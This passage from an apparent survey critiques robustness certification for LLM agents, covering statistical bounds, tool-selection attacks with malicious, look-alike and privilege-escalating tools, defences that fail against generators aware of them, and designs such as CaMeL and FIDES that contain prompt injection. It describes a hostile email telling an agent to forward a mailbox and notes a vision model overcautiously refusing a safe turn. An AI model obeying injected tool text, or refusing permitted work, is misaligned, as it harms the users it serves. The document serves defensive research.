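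*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a stricter check. Before the agent calls any tool, its software verifies a signed statement about the server against a list of trusted keys, and it permits only the tools the operator has approved for that server. This would keep out an entry that an unknown publisher added overnight. Metere states that the check does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its approved tools.

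*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature proves who published the code, not what the code does. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for signed build records, describes an attack on the TanStack software libraries in which 84 malicious packages carried valid records that named the correct repository. A certifier that checked only where the packages came from would have correctly verified the origin of all 84 and still let in the malicious code.

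*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence about a tool's behaviour by testing it from the outside. It records the tool's responses to a set of test inputs when someone first approves it. Before later use, it repeats a secret random selection of those inputs and refuses the tool if the responses no longer match. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 tools changed their responses even though their version numbers stayed the same, so a single approval can become outdated quickly. Two tools whose behaviour had changed always passed because none of the inputs triggered the change. A tool that leaks data but returns the expected response would also pass, as would one that was already malicious when approved.

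If a tool runs on its publisher's own server, a corrupt publisher could recognise requests from testing laboratories and answer only those correctly. Reports from several laboratories would then all depend on the publisher, as well as on the laboratory that wrote each one, and the minimum hitting set would contain one party, as it does for the tool's description. Laboratories could avoid this dependence if they inspected the code and could confirm that the agent runs the same code.

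## Bounding a failure rate by repeated trials

Source counting certifies the values in an action but not the choice of tool, and smoothing covers changes to only a few words. Where neither method applies, an evaluator can still run repeated trials to compute a sampling certificate, which bounds the failure rate.

The evaluator first specifies a distribution of inputs, for example by writing a program that picks a booking request and five hostile tools at random and adds the tools to the pool. The program draws n independent cases, the agent runs once on each, and a fixed rule scores each run as a success or a failure. The unknown quantity is p, the agent's probability of success on a new case from the same distribution.

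Suppose that 1,000 trials produce no failure. An agent with success rate p gets through 1,000 trials without a failure with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.997 this is just under 5 per cent, and for any worse agent it is smaller still. The evaluator can therefore state, with 95 per cent confidence, that

$$p\;\ge\;0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.997.$$

If some trials fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. With k successes in n trials, the lower bound is the value of p that solves

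$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

Five failures in 1,000 trials reduce the lower bound on the success rate to 0.990. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation, so the confidence level holds for small samples too. An evaluator who wants both a lower and an upper bound splits the 5 per cent error probability equally between them, and 1,000 trials without a failure then give a lower bound of 0.996.

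The 95 per cent confidence level means that the procedure produces a wrong bound in at most one test in twenty. The bound also tightens slowly. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. An agent that makes many decisions in a row faces the remaining risk at each one.

### An average can hide the worst case

Let q(x) be the agent's chance of success on a particular input x. The sampling certificate bounds the average of q over the declared distribution D, and an average is never below its smallest term:

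$$\min_{x}q(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[q(x)\right].$$

The distribution might contain 10,000 equally likely tool descriptions, of which the selector handles 9,999 correctly and always fails on the last. Its average success rate is 0.9999. A test of 1,000 random draws misses the bad description 90 per cent of the time, and the evaluator then certifies a success rate of at least 0.997. That bound is correct, but an attacker who finds the bad description can submit it every time.

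An upper bound on the average success rate is also an upper bound on the worst case. If the evaluator shows that the average is at most 0.10, then at least one input in the distribution has a success rate of 0.10 or less. This assumes only that the attacker could produce the inputs in the distribution. Unlike a high lower bound, a low upper bound is therefore evidence about worst-case safety. Yeon and colleagues rely on this inference when they apply the method to tool selection.

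### Writing the distribution as a program

Most of the effort goes into specifying the distribution, and *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a small programming language for this. The programmer describes possible scenarios as a graph, for example one that links questions to related questions. Each run of the program samples part of the graph, turns it into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and passes the response to a judge, which may be a text-matching rule or another model. Lumos repeats this n times from the same starting state and computes the bound. One trial can be a whole conversation in which each question depends on the model's previous answer, because only separate trials have to be independent.

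In one test, a simulator rendered driving scenes and the program asked a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. In clear weather, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate was 0.78 to 0.88. In heavy rain it was 0.03 to 0.10. (The paper gives a sample size of 200, but its figure of 83.2 per cent correct in clear weather isn't a possible share of 200 answers. The intervals fit 250.)

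The upper bound of 0.10 shows that the model fails this specification badly in rain. It is less clear that the failure is a critical safety risk, as Chaudhary and colleagues call it. In the example they print, the model advises against the turn because visibility is poor, and they describe it as more cautious than it needs to be. The certificate shows how often the model violates the specification, but someone still has to judge whether those violations are dangerous.

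Chaudhary and colleagues also claim that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed systems. That claim is too strong for pipelines designed to have provable guarantees, such as RobustRAG, which has a worst-case certificate that, like statistical certification, does not require the model's weights.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A model's output is random even for a fixed prompt, and a harmful output may be too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, how to make an explosive. They counted any answer that named one of three chemicals as harmful. With a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, enough for roughly 70 short answers, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers. At one randomness setting,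 the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 0.049, which is too wide to be of much use to an evaluator.

Their alternative adds up probabilities instead of counting samples. All possible answers form a tree, in which each step adds one token and the model assigns that token a probability. The program repeatedly extends the branch that looks most likely to turn harmful, based on the model's internal activations and the branch's probability so far. When the judge flags a partial answer, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the program adds the probability of the whole branch to a running total.

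The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because it includes only some of the harmful branches. A poor choice of branches weakens the bound but does not make it wrong, and the bound does not depend on a confidence level. In the test above, the bound was about 0.0000006 with the same token budget. If the true rate were close to that, ordinary sampling would need about 1.7 million answers to produce one harmful answer on average.

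This, too, is only evidence of weakness. The search proves that the model can produce a flagged answer but not that such answers are rare, so the failure rate could still be anywhere between 0.0000006 and 0.049. The search also requires access to the model's internals. A selector that answers with only a tool name would be easier to assess, since a defender who can read the token probabilities could add up the probabilities of the token sequences that spell each of the ten names on a slate. That would give nearly the exact chance of each choice, though only for one prompt.

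*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples to estimate the probability of rare outputs. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results to match the original. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary testing with that many samples would usually find no failures. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the estimate has no guarantee. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce, the estimate may well be too low.

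### Trials that depend on each other

The binomial calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 50 booking requests, each worded 20 ways, and all wordings of a request succeed or fail together. The evaluator then has only 50 independent trials, and the lower bound after a run with no failures falls from 0.997 to 0.942.

In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated a similar mistake. Eight equally good systems attempted 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. In 18.8 per cent of simulations, treating all the tasks as independent led to a false finding that some system was better than another. Treating each repository as a unit reduced this rate to 3.5 per cent.

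Software can also make trials dependent on each other. Chaudhary and colleagues require that tools and judges keep no memory between runs, which rules out cached answers, and that their behaviour stays fixed throughout the test. The second condition fails if a provider updates a hosted model during the test.

The evaluator also has to fix n in advance. Someone who checks the interval after every trial and stops when it looks good will stop too often on a lucky streak. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary approximate 95 per cent intervals, recomputed after each of up to 3,000 cases, contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 per cent of runs. Confidence sequences, which are intervals built for continuous checking, did so in 99.5 per cent of runs but were wider.

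### An attacker who does not follow the distribution

An attacker may use inputs from outside the declared distribution, and even one who stays within it can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. If a filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 65 per cent.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, tested this on guardrails, which are language models instructed to answer "BLOCK" or "ALLOW" for each input. They took 30 attacks and tried up to 100 variants of each. One guardrail prompt, tuned for average accuracy, let through at least one variant within 40 tries for 80 per cent of the attacks. A prompt certified to miss at most 10 per cent of single attacks let through at least one variant within 100 tries for no more than 7 per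 cent of them.

That result is encouraging, but the certificate does not cover it, as Jawad and colleagues say. The 7 per cent figure represents two failures in 30 attacks, which is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 20 per cent. The prompt also blocked 42 per cent of harmless inputs in the main test.

### A judge that makes mistakes

Scoring is simple when a program can compare the selected tool with a list of acceptable ones. For free text, evaluators often use a language model as the judge, and the certificate then bounds the rate of failures the judge flags. If the judge flags only 30 per cent of failures and never raises a false alarm, 1,000 trials with no flagged failures rule out a true failure rate above 1 per cent. With an error-free judge, the same result would rule out a rate above 0.3 per cent.

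Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set of human labels. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR the share of successes that it flags by mistake. A system with true failure rate R then has a flagged rate of

$$R_J=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,R.$$

To certify that R is below a limit, the evaluator converts the limit with this formula, then lowers the result to allow for uncertainty in the two estimated rates. The table shows roughly how low the true failure rate must be for an even chance of passing under their method at 95 per cent confidence, given a limit of 25 per cent, 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge.

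| Evidence | True failure rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 18% |
| With a judge that flags 80% of failures and 10% of successes | 17% |
| With a judge that flags 95% of failures and 2% of successes | 22% |
| With the weaker judge, if its error rates were known exactly | 24% |

The weaker judge's 10,000 labels are worth nothing here, because 100 human labels don't measure its error rates well enough.

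The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the human-labelled cases as on the system under test. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges that scored web agents. The judges recognised 84 to 88 per cent of successful runs among the shortest third of runs, but 18 to 48 per cent among the longest. In a partly simulated test with four agents, nominal 95 per cent intervals based on a single pair of error rates contained the true value 1.6 per cent of the time. Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's own runs, drawn with known probabilities.

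### Choosing the winner on the data that certifies it

Developers usually test several versions of a system and keep the best. Suppose that 20 guardrail prompts each miss slightly more than 10 per cent of attacks, so none meets a limit of 10 per cent. A test at 90 per cent confidence has up to a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing each one. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be up to 88 per cent. The real figure is probably lower because the 20 prompts face the same attacks, but a developer who keeps whichever prompt passes is still keeping one that passed by chance.

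Jawad and colleagues handle this in two ways. Their simpler method, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and fixes the list before using the certification data. It then divides the permitted error probability by 20 (a Bonferroni correction), so each candidate must pass at 99.5 per cent confidence. Among those that pass, it selects the one that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs. The correction makes the test stricter. On one dataset with 149 attacks for certification and a 10 per cent limit on the miss rate, a single prompt could miss up to nine attacks and pass, while each of 20 candidates could miss only five.

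CPS found no prompt that passed in four of twelve settings. The other method, CRISP, uses the test results to write better prompts. Each result reveals something about the certification data, so later prompts could fit those particular attacks. CRISP therefore restricts what the search can learn. It compares a bound computed from the training data with one computed from the certification data. If the training bound is more conservative, the search receives only the training bound. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure, and the program deducts this disclosure from a limited budget. Each further check must also meet a stricter confidence level, and the search stops when the budget runs out.

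CRISP found a prompt that passed in all twelve settings. Jawad and colleagues then repeated the procedure on 50 random divisions of one dataset, with the missed-attack rate limited to 20 per cent. It certified a prompt in 49 of them, and in all 49 the rate on separate test data stayed below the limit, averaging 9 per cent. Since all 50 divisions came from the same pool of examples, the repeated trials test the statistics but not the choice of distribution. A new mix of attacks or an update to the model behind the guardrail can invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then need fresh data to recertify the prompt.

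## Measured bounds for tool selection

Yeon and colleagues' method, LLMCert-T, treats the retriever and the selector as a black box. It runs repeated trials to estimate how often they pick a suitable tool while a simulated publisher keeps adding misleading entries to the pool of tools. The reported figures are upper bounds on the success rate with 95 per cent confidence, so a low figure is evidence of weakness.

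### One trial, up to ten rounds

A trial starts with a random query from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard set of tool-use tasks. A language model has already paraphrased each query five ways and embedded it in a short narrative, and the program draws one of these versions.

A second language model, the generator, then writes five tools for that query. Ordinary code makes them look more like real registry entries. It can copy the argument schema of an honest tool, replace letters in a name with look-alikes from other alphabets, and append a marker such as "v2", "[official]" or "all-in-one". The retriever ranks the 300 original tools with the five new ones and passes on the top ten. The selector picks one of the ten, and a judge decides whether the choice is suitable. If it is, the generator receives the selector's choice and writes five more persuasive tools to replace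 the previous five.

This continues for up to ten rounds. If J is 1 for a suitable choice and 0 otherwise, and t̂⁽ʳ⁾ is the tool chosen in round r for query u, the result of the trial is

$$Z_u=\prod_{r=1}^{10}J\!\left(u,\hat t^{(r)}\right).$$

One wrong choice makes the product zero, so the program can end the trial after the first error. The rounds of a trial depend on each other, so each trial counts as a single observation. In the main configuration, 1,000 trials needed about 4,200 selections on average, instead of the maximum 10,000, and took about three and a half hours on four graphics processors.

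The booking case, in which the selector picked TimeBridge Pro in nine of ten rounds, doesn't fit these rules. Under them, the trial would have ended the first time the selector picked the tool, and the generator would have replaced it after each round. Yeon and colleagues probably let the run continue as an illustration.

### Five specifications

LLMCert-T tests five specifications, each with a generator instructed to cause one kind of failure. The bounds in the table are for Llama 3.1 8B as the selector and the smaller Gemma-3 4B as the generator.

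| Specification | Condition for success in each round | Upper bound after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor selection | The selector picks a suitable tool although others look more authoritative | 0.20 |
| Slate saturation | A suitable tool stays available despite near-duplicates | 0.20 |
| Privilege escalation | The chosen tool needs no more rights than the user has | 0.65 |
| Abstention trigger | The selector picks a suitable tool instead of refusing | 0.73 |
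| Intent shifting | The chosen tool does what the user asked, not something related | 0.75 |

On the original pool, the lower bounds on success were between 0.69 and 0.75 for the four main selectors, which had 4 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with these bounds, the first two specifications show a very large decline, the third a smaller one, and the last two almost none. Yeon and colleagues write in their introduction that the bound for every specification lies strictly below the clean lower bound. But in their appendix, which covers all 16 generator-selector pairs, they report no consistent decline for intent shifting and an average gap of only about 0.05 for abstention.

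The selector could avoid some of these failures because the tools' metadata contains enough information to reject the wrong tool. In the privilege test, a user asked for a list of sent emails, and the selector chose gmail.list_sent_full [enterprise] in four of ten rounds. The tool's description stated that it required administrator rights, supposedly "for compliance logging". In the intent test, a user wanted to find a song by its lyrics, and the selector sometimes chose a tool that searches by title.

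The two specifications with the lowest bounds are different. The description of TimeBridge Pro matches the booking request, and nothing in the slate shows that the tool has no code, so a careful comparison of the description with the request would not have exposed it. Yeon and colleagues conclude that selectors give more weight to words like "official" than to such a comparison, and this may be true of many of their other distractors.

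Near-duplicates make the problem worse because one method of producing them copies a tool's description and argument schema exactly. If five such copies share the slate with the original, a selector that cannot tell them apart picks the original in one round out of six. A stronger model could improve on this only by noticing the look-alike letters in the names or by using evidence from outside the slate. The bounds of 0.20 therefore reflect both the pipeline's lack of a trusted source of information about its tools and the weakness of a particular language model.

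### Failures in the retriever and in the selector

To separate the retriever's effect from the selector's, Yeon and colleagues forced the retriever to put a suitable tool on every slate, which raised the upper bound from 0.20 to 0.43. Retrieval therefore accounts for part of the decline, but even with a suitable tool always available, the selector made at least one wrong choice in more than half of the trials.

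The bound also fell when ten tools were inserted per round instead of one, from 0.39 to 0.09 for distractor selection and from 0.47 to 0.08 for saturation. A keyword-based retriever did worse than one that compares meanings, with a bound of 0.10 for distractor selection.

A longer slate raises the bound for saturation but lowers it for distractor selection, because it keeps more of the honest tools but also gives the selector more distractors to choose from. On a second pool of 300 tools, taken from machine-readable descriptions of web services, the bounds for saturation and distractor selection were 0.08 and 0.23 with a slate of five, and 0.28 and 0.17 with a slate of 15.

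Several cooperating models were not reliably better than one. For four agents built with LangGraph, a multi-agent framework, the bound for distractor selection fell from 0.20 to 0.08. With AutoGen, another such framework, it rose to 0.27, and to 0.37 when the agents had to exchange structured messages.

The saturation results are hard to reconcile with the stated rules. Yeon and colleagues report that near-duplicates pushed the benchmark's reference tool off the slate within ten rounds in 89 per cent of trials. Under the rule r + k ≤ N, five inserted tools can push a tool off the slate only if it originally ranked sixth or lower, so the reference tool must have ranked that low in at least 89 per cent of trials. That would be surprisingly poor for a pipeline that found a suitable tool for about 77 per cent of queries on the original pool.

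In the example of a user who wants the weather in Berlin, duplicates fill all ten places by round five, which is more than five tools could fill. Both results would make sense if tools from earlier rounds stayed in the pool. The attacker would then have up to 50 tools by the last round, and the ten-round bounds would describe a considerably stronger attacker than one with a budget of five.

### How the claim changed

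The method was originally called ToolCert and reported the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the upper end. The version submitted in October 2025, *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025), presented this lower bound on accuracy as a guarantee about the agent's worst-case performance. The ICLR 2026 workshop version, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, renamed the method CATS and kept the same claim, reporting that the certified lower bound "drops close to zero" under the strongest attacks.

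The later paper on LLMCert-T reports upper bounds instead. The table compares the two, with ToolCert's lower bounds after one, five and ten rounds.

| Specification | ToolCert: at least, after 1 / 5 / 10 rounds | LLMCert-T: at most, after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor selection | 0.18 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Slate saturation | 0.43 / 0.20 / 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.86 / 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.65 |
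| Abstention trigger | 0.83 / 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Intent shifting | 0.73 / 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.75 |

A lower bound of zero on the success rate holds for every agent, even one that never makes a mistake. The bound can be low because the agent often fails or because the evaluator ran few trials. For example, an agent that succeeds in its only trial gets a lower bound of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. Readers who know the number of trials can calculate the measured success rate from the bound, but the certificate does not guarantee that rate.

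An upper bound of 0.20 rules out any higher success rate at the stated confidence, which supports the claim that these agents are fragile. Running fewer trials would raise the bound, so a small sample cannot make an agent seem more fragile by this measure, apart from the 5 per cent risk of error.

The lower bound was also wrongly called "worst-case". ToolCert drew its hostile tools at random from a generator, so its lower bound covered only the average over that generator's tools. An upper bound on the average, though, also applies to the worst case.

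The two versions also report different measurements. ToolCert reported a clean accuracy of 0.92 for the agent, whereas the later version reports 0.77 for the single Llama selector. Under privilege escalation, the success rate after ten rounds was at least 0.70 in the first version and at most 0.65 in the second. For distractor selection, an interval would have to run from 0.00 to 0.20 to fit both versions. An interval from 1,000 trials is only about five percentage points wide, and a 20-point interval would come from about 22 trials. The change in the claim is an improvement, but the earlier near-zero results and the later bound of 0.20 are unlikely to come from the same runs.

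### Ten correct choices compared with one

Yeon and colleagues compare the bound of 0.20 with a clean score that counts a single choice. The comparison is uneven because an agent has to choose correctly ten times in a row to pass a trial with inserted tools. They do not report a score for ten rounds on the original pool.

How much this matters depends on how the agent's failures are distributed. Let q be its chance of choosing correctly for a particular query on the original pool. If each round is a fresh attempt at the same query, the clean score over ten rounds is the average of q¹⁰, which satisfies

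$$\left(\mathbb{E}[q]\right)^{10}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[q^{10}\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[q].$$

With an average of 0.77, the ten-round score could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77. It would be 0.07 if the agent had the same 77 per cent chance of success on every query, in which case an upper bound of 0.20 would show no decline. It would be 0.77 if the agent always handled 77 per cent of the queries correctly and always failed on the rest.

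The other specifications suggest that the true figure is near the top of this range. In the intent-shifting test, the bound of 0.75 corresponds to a measured success rate of about 0.73 over ten rounds. Unless the tools inserted for that test made the right choice easier, the agent would do about as well without them. The agent's choice of tool therefore seems to depend mostly on the query and to change little from round to round.

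After one round, before the generator had received any feedback, the upper bound was 0.50 for distractor selection and 0.55 for saturation, both well below the clean lower bounds of 0.69 to 0.75. Because each side of this comparison counts one choice, it is stronger evidence for the effect of the inserted tools than the larger gap at ten rounds. An ordinary attack test on 100 cases gave a similar result, with 48 per cent of choices correct.

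The one-round figure also weakens one argument for the method's design. Yeon and colleagues write that a generator without feedback would produce a bound close to the clean score, because most of its tools would have little effect. But the generator has no feedback in the first round, and the bound still fell to 0.50 in that round. Feedback and repeated attempts account for the further decline to 0.20, but the ten-round test does not separate their effects.

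In the comparison with simpler ways of generating hostile tools, some samplers produced upper bounds above 0.81, the figure reported with no inserted tools. Taken literally, this means the hostile tools helped the agent. The appendix does not explain the result. Sampling error could account for a small difference, and so could a smaller number of trials, since a measured success rate of 77 per cent gives an upper bound of 0.79 from 1,000 trials and 0.84 from 100. An inserted tool might also push a confusing honest tool off the slate. The higher bounds cannot come from the judge accepting useful inserted tools, because its first check fails any tool outside a fixed list.

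### A judge and a generator that are also language models

After that first check, the judge combines rule-based matching with a language model's verdict, and its mistakes affect the bound. To measure them, two authors relabelled 200 trial outcomes without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels, and a third person settled 13 disagreements. The judge's verdicts matched the final labels in 93 per cent of cases. It wrongly accepted eight and wrongly rejected six.

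Yeon and colleagues correct the bounds only for outcomes that the judge wrongly accepted. It wrongly accepted one of the 40 audited outcomes for distractor selection and two of the 40 for saturation. Removing the same shares of the 1,000 trials (2.5% and 5%) from the successes lowers the bounds from 0.20 to 0.18 for distractor selection and to 0.15 for saturation.

Wrongly rejected cases matter more for an upper bound because they can make it too low. Each of these two specifications had one such case among its 40 outcomes. Correcting for both kinds of error returns the bound for distractor selection to 0.20 and puts the bound for saturation at about 0.18. With a sample of only 40, however, one error is compatible with a true rate of about 11 per cent. If the judge had wrongly rejected that share of all trials and wrongly accepted none, the bound for distractor selection would rise to about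 0.32. That is still less than half of the clean lower bound, so errors of this size would not overturn the finding of fragility, but they could easily erase the small differences for abstention and intent shifting.

Replacing the judge made little difference on the audited sample. A larger model, Phi-4 14B, agreed with the original judge in 94.5 per cent of cases, and a purely rule-based judge agreed in 89 per cent. Neither changed the overall success rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. Yeon and colleagues describe Phi-4 as distinct from any selector, although it is one of the four main selectors. Llama was the selector in all the audited trials, so Phi-4 was not judging its own choices there.

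The bound also depends on which model the evaluator chooses to generate the tools. The 95 per cent confidence level accounts for random variation in sampling, but not for this choice. A weak generator would write less convincing tools, which would raise the bound and make the same agent look safer. A bound obtained with Gemma-3 4B, a small model by current standards, therefore doesn't limit what a publisher with a stronger model could do.

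None of the four main selectors was a frontier model, and the largest, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters. The only proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, appears in a test of whether hostile tools work on models they were not written for. The generator refined tools against one selector for ten rounds, and the program then showed them unchanged to another selector. The upper bounds were 0.32 to 0.47 for the four open models and 0.40 to 0.55 for Gemini. Gemini was somewhat more robust, but the tools also worked on it.

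This is limited evidence about larger or newer models. GPT-4o resisted SEEM's small edits much better than the open models did, but ToolHijacker's complete entries worked on all eight selectors in its tests. Models also favour particular tools when no attacker is simulated. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that editing a tool's description alone can drastically increase its use. *BiasBusters* reports that when several tools did the same job, seven models fixated on one provider or favoured tools listed earlier. A frontier model might well read privilege levels and descriptions more carefully than Llama 3.1 8B, but it would be no better at telling an honest description from an identical false one.

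### Recovering from a wrong choice

Ending a trial at the first mistake makes sense when the mistake is irreversible, such as when a tool leaks a password. But an agent can try another tool if a weather tool returns nothing useful, so Yeon and colleagues tested agents that could retry after simulated feedback, such as a permission error or an irrelevant result. Each figure below is an upper bound on success after one round of inserted tools.

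| Retry rule | Distractor selection | Slate saturation |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One retry | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One retry, with the failed tool removed | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Two retries, with the feedback added to the prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 |

A plain retry helps little. For distractor selection, we can infer from the figures that the agent recovered from about 13 per cent of its mistakes. Removing the failed tool raised that share to about a quarter, probably because the agent otherwise tended to make the same choice again. With two retries and feedback, it recovered from nearly 40 per cent.

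Yeon and colleagues conclude that retries don't close the gap. However, the bounds of 0.70 and 0.73 fall within the range of clean lower bounds for the four selectors, so the test gives little certified evidence of a decline for these two specifications. The result also depends on the feedback the agent receives. If a hostile tool returns a plausible answer instead of an error, as the duplicate in the Berlin example did with stored weather data, the agent has no reason to retry.

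### Five mitigations and a generator that knows about them

Yeon and colleagues also tested five defences on the two hardest specifications. Three filter entries or change how the pipeline handles them: a hardened retriever, a monitor for unusual entries, and a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. The other two, StruQ and SecAlign, train the selector to ignore instructions hidden in data. In a second test, they told the generator which defence was in use, so it could, for example, avoid words that a filter would flag. Each cell gives the upper bound after ten rounds, first for the ordinary generator and then for the informed one.

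| Defence | Distractor selection | Slate saturation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hardened retriever | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.45 / 0.24 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.39 / 0.24 |
| Monitor for unusual entries | 0.26 / 0.21 | 0.24 / 0.22 |
| SecAlign | 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.27 |
| StruQ | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.22 |

The hardened retriever and the perplexity filter roughly doubled the bound for saturation against the ordinary generator. Most of that gain disappeared when the generator had information about these defences. A developer who had tested them only against the ordinary generator would have greatly overestimated both.

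SecAlign kept the largest improvement against the informed generator, but it was small. A likely reason SecAlign and StruQ did poorly is that a distractor doesn't need to contain an instruction. It can instead make a false claim about a product, such as "Enterprise-grade, verified room-booking solution", and a selector has to use product claims to choose a tool.

Even the informed generator is only one attack on each defence. Its results show that these defences fail against this generator on these two specifications, and a more capable generator could lower the bounds. The 0.45 figure for the hardened retriever is an upper bound, so it can't serve as a guarantee.

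### What the bound says about other publishers

Each certificate applies to one declared process, defined by its queries, tool pool, generator and number of rounds. Yeon and colleagues say that substantial changes to the pool require a new evaluation. When they added 1,000 harmless tools to the pool of 300, the bounds fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 for distractor selection and from 0.22 to 0.19 for saturation.

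They propose a lightweight check for deciding when to run a new evaluation. The operator runs the retriever on a fixed set of requests before and after an update, measures how much the slates have changed, and counts how many suitable tools have dropped out. A large change triggers the full evaluation. This check would detect many new near-duplicate tools but could miss a rewritten description that leaves the slate unchanged and changes only the selector's choice.

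In one respect, the declared process is easier for the attacker than a real registry, because the generator writes its tools after reading the exact query. A real publisher must write a description before users make requests. The difference may be small for common requests such as booking a room, since a publisher can guess the wording or practise on its own copy of the agent. For unusual requests, the bound may overstate what a publisher could achieve.

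In other respects the process is easier for the agent. The generator is a small model that uses a fixed list of persuasive markers and adds at most five tools per round under the stated rules. An attacker could hire a skilled writer or, as in ToolFlood, publish 145 tools for one task. The bound of 0.75 for intent shifting gives no assurance against such an attacker.

Yeon and colleagues suggest that operators could use these bounds to set deployment thresholds. A low upper bound can justify rejecting an agent. But approving agents for a high upper bound would reward operators for testing less, because a single successful trial gives an upper bound of 1. Approval would require a lower bound computed from enough trials, and that bound would hold only for publishers whose tools follow the generator's distribution.

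## Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Training the selector and filtering its input gave little protection against the tools in Yeon and colleagues' tests. System design can instead guarantee limits on what a misled model can do. These guarantees mainly address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read.

### A plan written before the agent reads any email

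CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between a planner that can call tools but reads only the user's request and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the ordinary software that connects the two models and lets the planner refer to a result by a variable name without seeing its content.

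A user might ask an agent to "Summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to Dana" when one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The planner writes a program with three steps: fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to Dana. An interpreter then runs the program. The hostile email reaches only the quarantined model. It may cause a false summary, which Dana will receive, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

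The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and checks each call against a policy, for example that Dana is allowed to read these emails. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee that CaMeL and similar systems give. Every tool call either satisfies the policy or is blocked, in which case a person can review it. If the labels and policy are correct, the guarantee holds even when the quarantined model doesn't resist the attack.

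The drawback of this design is that the planner can't react to what the tools return. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to web browsing, has the planner write branches in advance. The quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question, and the interpreter uses the answer to pick a branch. Hostile text can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one.

### Labels that travel with the data

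Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES, whose planner works step by step and may look at some results. Each piece of data has a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and anything computed from both gets U. The planner's context, meaning everything it has read so far, has a label too. In the strictest version, a program allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if

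$$\ell_c\sqcup\ell_1\sqcup\dots\sqcup\ell_n=T.$$

Here ℓ_c is the label of the context in which the planner chose the call, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the arguments, and ⊔ combines labels, so that T ⊔ U = U. A single untrusted input therefore blocks the call. A second set of labels records who may read each item, so the program can stop the agent from sending data to anyone else.

Suppose the user now writes "Read my three latest emails, and if one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." FIDES labels the emails U and shows the planner only variable names, so the context stays T. The planner has a quarantined model check for a meeting request, restricts the answer to true or false, and reads that answer. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

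The strict rule would block this last call, because the planner has seen an untrusted answer and the event details come from an email. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser rule for such cases, since a single true-or-false answer has no room for an instruction. A hostile email could still put a bogus meeting in the calendar, but it couldn't make the agent forward the mailbox. (The version of FIDES in their benchmark tests did not include these restricted answers.)

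Choosing a rule is harder for payments. A looser rule could let an invoice supply the attacker's account number for a payment, but in Pandey and colleagues' comparison, the system made no payments under the strict information-flow defence.

The formal guarantee in the FIDES paper is a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of one sequence of tool calls on the stored data, and write d₁ =_L d₂ if two versions of the data agree on everything public. The property is

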